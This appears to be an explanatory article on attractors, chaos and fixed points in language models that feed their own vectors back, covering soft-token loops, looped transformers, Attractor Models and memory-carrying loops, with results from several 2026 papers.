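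The meaning of the steering vector had little to do with the chaos. In a broader scan, the philosophical direction made 6.8% of settings chaotic, compared with 7.6–12.5% for three random directions of the same length. The direction did affect which texts appeared. Without any steering, temperature produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

Rounding errors made it possible to test whether the loops recover from small disturbances. Jones ran the same loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches, which alters the last digits of the arithmetic. The printed text differed between runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. In most of the periodic loops, the disturbed state evidently returned to the loop, as expected with an attractor.

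The text sometimes repeated even when the internal state did not. In 65 of the 182 chaotic settings found along one line of settings, the printed text repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while the vector behind it never repeated. In one case, a line break was always the most likely token at the same point in the cycle, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254. Ordinary generation would discard this variation at each step by keeping only the line break.

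The loop can also stay near a state for a long time without that state being an attractor. As Jones increased the steering, the stable "is it" cycle merged with an unstable one and both vanished. Just beyond that point, the loop still moved very slowly past where the cycle had been, taking 144 rounds when the steering strength was 0.000003 above the critical value and 14 rounds when it was 0.0001 above. Jones used the model's derivatives to predict such delays at four other points where cycles vanish, and 42 of 48 predictions were within one round of the measured time.

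### Proving that a cycle attracts

A simulated cycle could be an artefact of rounding. Jones ruled this out for three cycles with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value. The calculation covered all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and its full vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It proved that an eight-step cycle with the text ". This is there is a is a" exists and attracts nearby states. In simulation, a small displacement from this cycle shrinks to about 1% of its size in each round.

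The other proof shows that the two-step cycle "is it" and the three-step cycle "The existence" both exist under the same prompt, temperature and steering, and that both attract nearby states. Because those inputs are identical, only the vector already in circulation can determine which cycle the loop follows. An activation pattern does sustain itself here, and the loop's behavior depends on its past as well as its prompt.

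The proofs guarantee only a basin of radius below 2^−680 around each of the two cycles, and they do not show which cycle the loop reaches from its usual starting vector. Simulations suggest that the basins are much larger. At a nearby setting, the loop reached "The existence" from its usual starting vector, but stayed on the "is it" cycle when it started there.

### How far this is from a chat

These results do not carry over directly to ordinary chat, because the soft-token map keeps the context fixed, while in a chat every token the model writes stays in the context. The "is it" cycle also depends on averaging competing continuations, such as "it" and "there", into one vector. When Jones's calculation returned only the most probable token, the cycle did not exist at any steering strength tested.

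Moving the set-up closer to practical use has different effects depending on the change. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at a third of the temperatures tested when it read only its last vector, and at more than four fifths when it read its last 8 or 16. Adding randomness, by averaging eight randomly sampled tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, cut the typical length of the slow passages near a vanished cycle from 120 steps to about 8.

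Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that returns averaged embeddings to the model and keeps them in a growing context, is even closer to a chat. With Qwen2.5-7B, changing the batch size altered its answers to 21% of 256 school maths problems, compared with 2.3% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning at temperature zero. But when the same procedure returned only the most probable token, changing the batch size still altered 17.6% of answers, so the instability may not come from the continuous vector. The procedure also answered at most 30% of the problems correctly. In three stronger reasoning models, Soft Thinking and ordinary sampling were about equally sensitive.

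### Looped transformers

A looped transformer returns its internal state before it calculates any token probabilities. It first converts the text into vectors e, then sends a state h through the same block of layers again and again:

h(r+1) = F(h(r), e)

The block's last layer passes its output back to the block's first layer, so a pattern can keep circulating as long as the loop continues. Many of these models also supply e again at every loop, which is called input injection. After a number of loops, the final layers turn h into a prediction of the next token.

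In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on school maths problems. The internal states of Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro's kept drifting. Once a model has settled, its state still changes from layer to layer within the block, but it goes through the same sequence in every loop.

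In Huginn, only 0.01% to 0.14% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point, depending on the system prompt. Under the prompt with the most failures, most of those tokens cycled instead. The exact figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by inspecting the paths.

These fixed points may depend on the injected text rather than sustain themselves, like the value the weak tanh map reaches with a constant input. Blayney and colleagues measured a carry-over factor, roughly the largest share of the old state that the linear part of the update keeps at each loop. It was 0.45–0.52 in three trained models, so this part alone would let the state fade if the text were no longer injected. In untrained networks, none of the designs settled properly without input injection. Each settled state is therefore probably an attractor held in place by its particular text. Removing the injected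 text after a trained model has settled would test this.

The carry-over factor also affects how well a model works when it runs for more loops than it was trained on. Blayney and colleagues trained small models on up to 16 loops and then ran them for as many as 128. Models with a factor of 0.25 predicted text about as well as before, but with a factor of 1, the models' states kept growing and their predictions got worse.

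### Solving for the fixed point

If the loop is going to settle anyway, a program can look for the end state directly. *Solve the Loop* introduces Attractor Models, which do this on purpose. An ordinary transformer proposes an output vector y₀, and a second, usually smaller, network A refines it. The program searches for a vector y that satisfies

y = A(y, y₀)

It extrapolates from the last few attempts and stops when another pass through A would hardly change the vector. Easy inputs can therefore take fewer steps than hard ones.

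An Attractor Model with 770 million parameters outperformed a standard transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that had trained on twice as much text. A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.1% of a set of hard mazes. The general-purpose models in the comparison solved none, but they were early reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini.

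During training, the first network's initial proposal moved closer and closer to the fixed point. Eventually the program could skip the search with little loss of quality, so training with the loop had partly taught the first network to work without the loop.

The name implies slightly more than the equation guarantees, because a solver can also find a fixed point that is not an attractor, such as zero in the tanh map with a gain of 2.

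Settling also saves memory. A looped model normally stores keys and values for every loop, but once the state stops changing, those from the last loop are enough. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* to cut the cache to a third of its size in models that ran five loops. This evidently works only if training has taught the model to settle. Models trained with varying numbers of loops lost at most 0.4 points of average accuracy, but a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of loops fell from 50.6% to 21.2% on school maths problems.

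### Computing an answer without keeping it

Running the same layers again does not guarantee that a model keeps a result it has computed. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow tables of rules, such as "in state A, input 0 leads to state B and output 1". The models read a table and 32 inputs and worked out one more position in each loop.

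Models trained to give the final answer at loop 32 had 100% accuracy at that loop, 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. Training had never required them to keep the answer. When Zhou and colleagues instead checked one randomly chosen position in each training example, the model had to preserve results from many loops earlier, and accuracy at loop 64 rose to 99.8%.

These states faded quickly but still controlled the rest of the computation. The researchers took the vector at position 8 from a run with different earlier inputs and inserted it at loop 8. In each of ten models, all 237 test cases then followed the other run exactly for the remaining 24 positions. A pattern can therefore have a long and precise effect without lasting itself, because it passes its content on to later positions.

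A position's vector may still be incomplete even when the answer it holds lasts. When the researchers froze each position's vector as soon as its answer was readable, the accuracy of the final answer fell to 4% in the models that had kept 99.8%. Freezing the vectors two loops later restored the accuracy. Later positions seem to need something that the vector acquires only after the answer appears.

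Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StateLoop*, gave each token a separate memory to carry from loop to loop. The memory S changes according to

S(k+1) = g × S(k) + (1 − g) × new information

where the model learns how much of the old content, g, to keep. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In models with about 410 million parameters and seven loops, it was 9.34 without the extra memory, 9.25 when they erased the memory before every update, and 9.04 when they let it persist. The advantage over a plain loop grew from about 0.14 with three loops to 0.30 with seven, so a plain loop seems to lose more useful information the longer it runs.

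This memory has to keep changing to be useful. Replacing its contents once with those from the previous loop raised perplexity only to 9.08, but freezing the memory from the third update onwards raised it to 18.41. In the basic version, the program discards the memory after predicting each token.

### When settling becomes a trap

Settling at a fixed point is useful when it gives a good answer, because extra loops then do no harm and the program can detect when to stop. But if the answer is wrong, further loops only reproduce it. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

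A fixed point can also be too attractive: if every input led to the same one, the model's output would not depend on the input. Attractor Models guard against this by supplying the first proposal y₀ again at every step, so that different proposals can lead to different end states.

When several attractors exist for the same input, the starting state determines which one the loop reaches. A text loop can end when the sampler picks an unlikely token, but a soft-token loop feeds back an exact average, so it has no random sampling to interrupt it. Once it is in a stable cycle, only a large enough disturbance or a change of settings can move it out.

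How long a trap lasts also depends on what the program carries from one token to the next. Huginn starts its loop from a random state for each token, not from the vector the previous token settled on. A bad state can still affect later tokens through the cache and the text. In the soft-token map, the vector carries over, so a stable cycle can trap it for the whole run.
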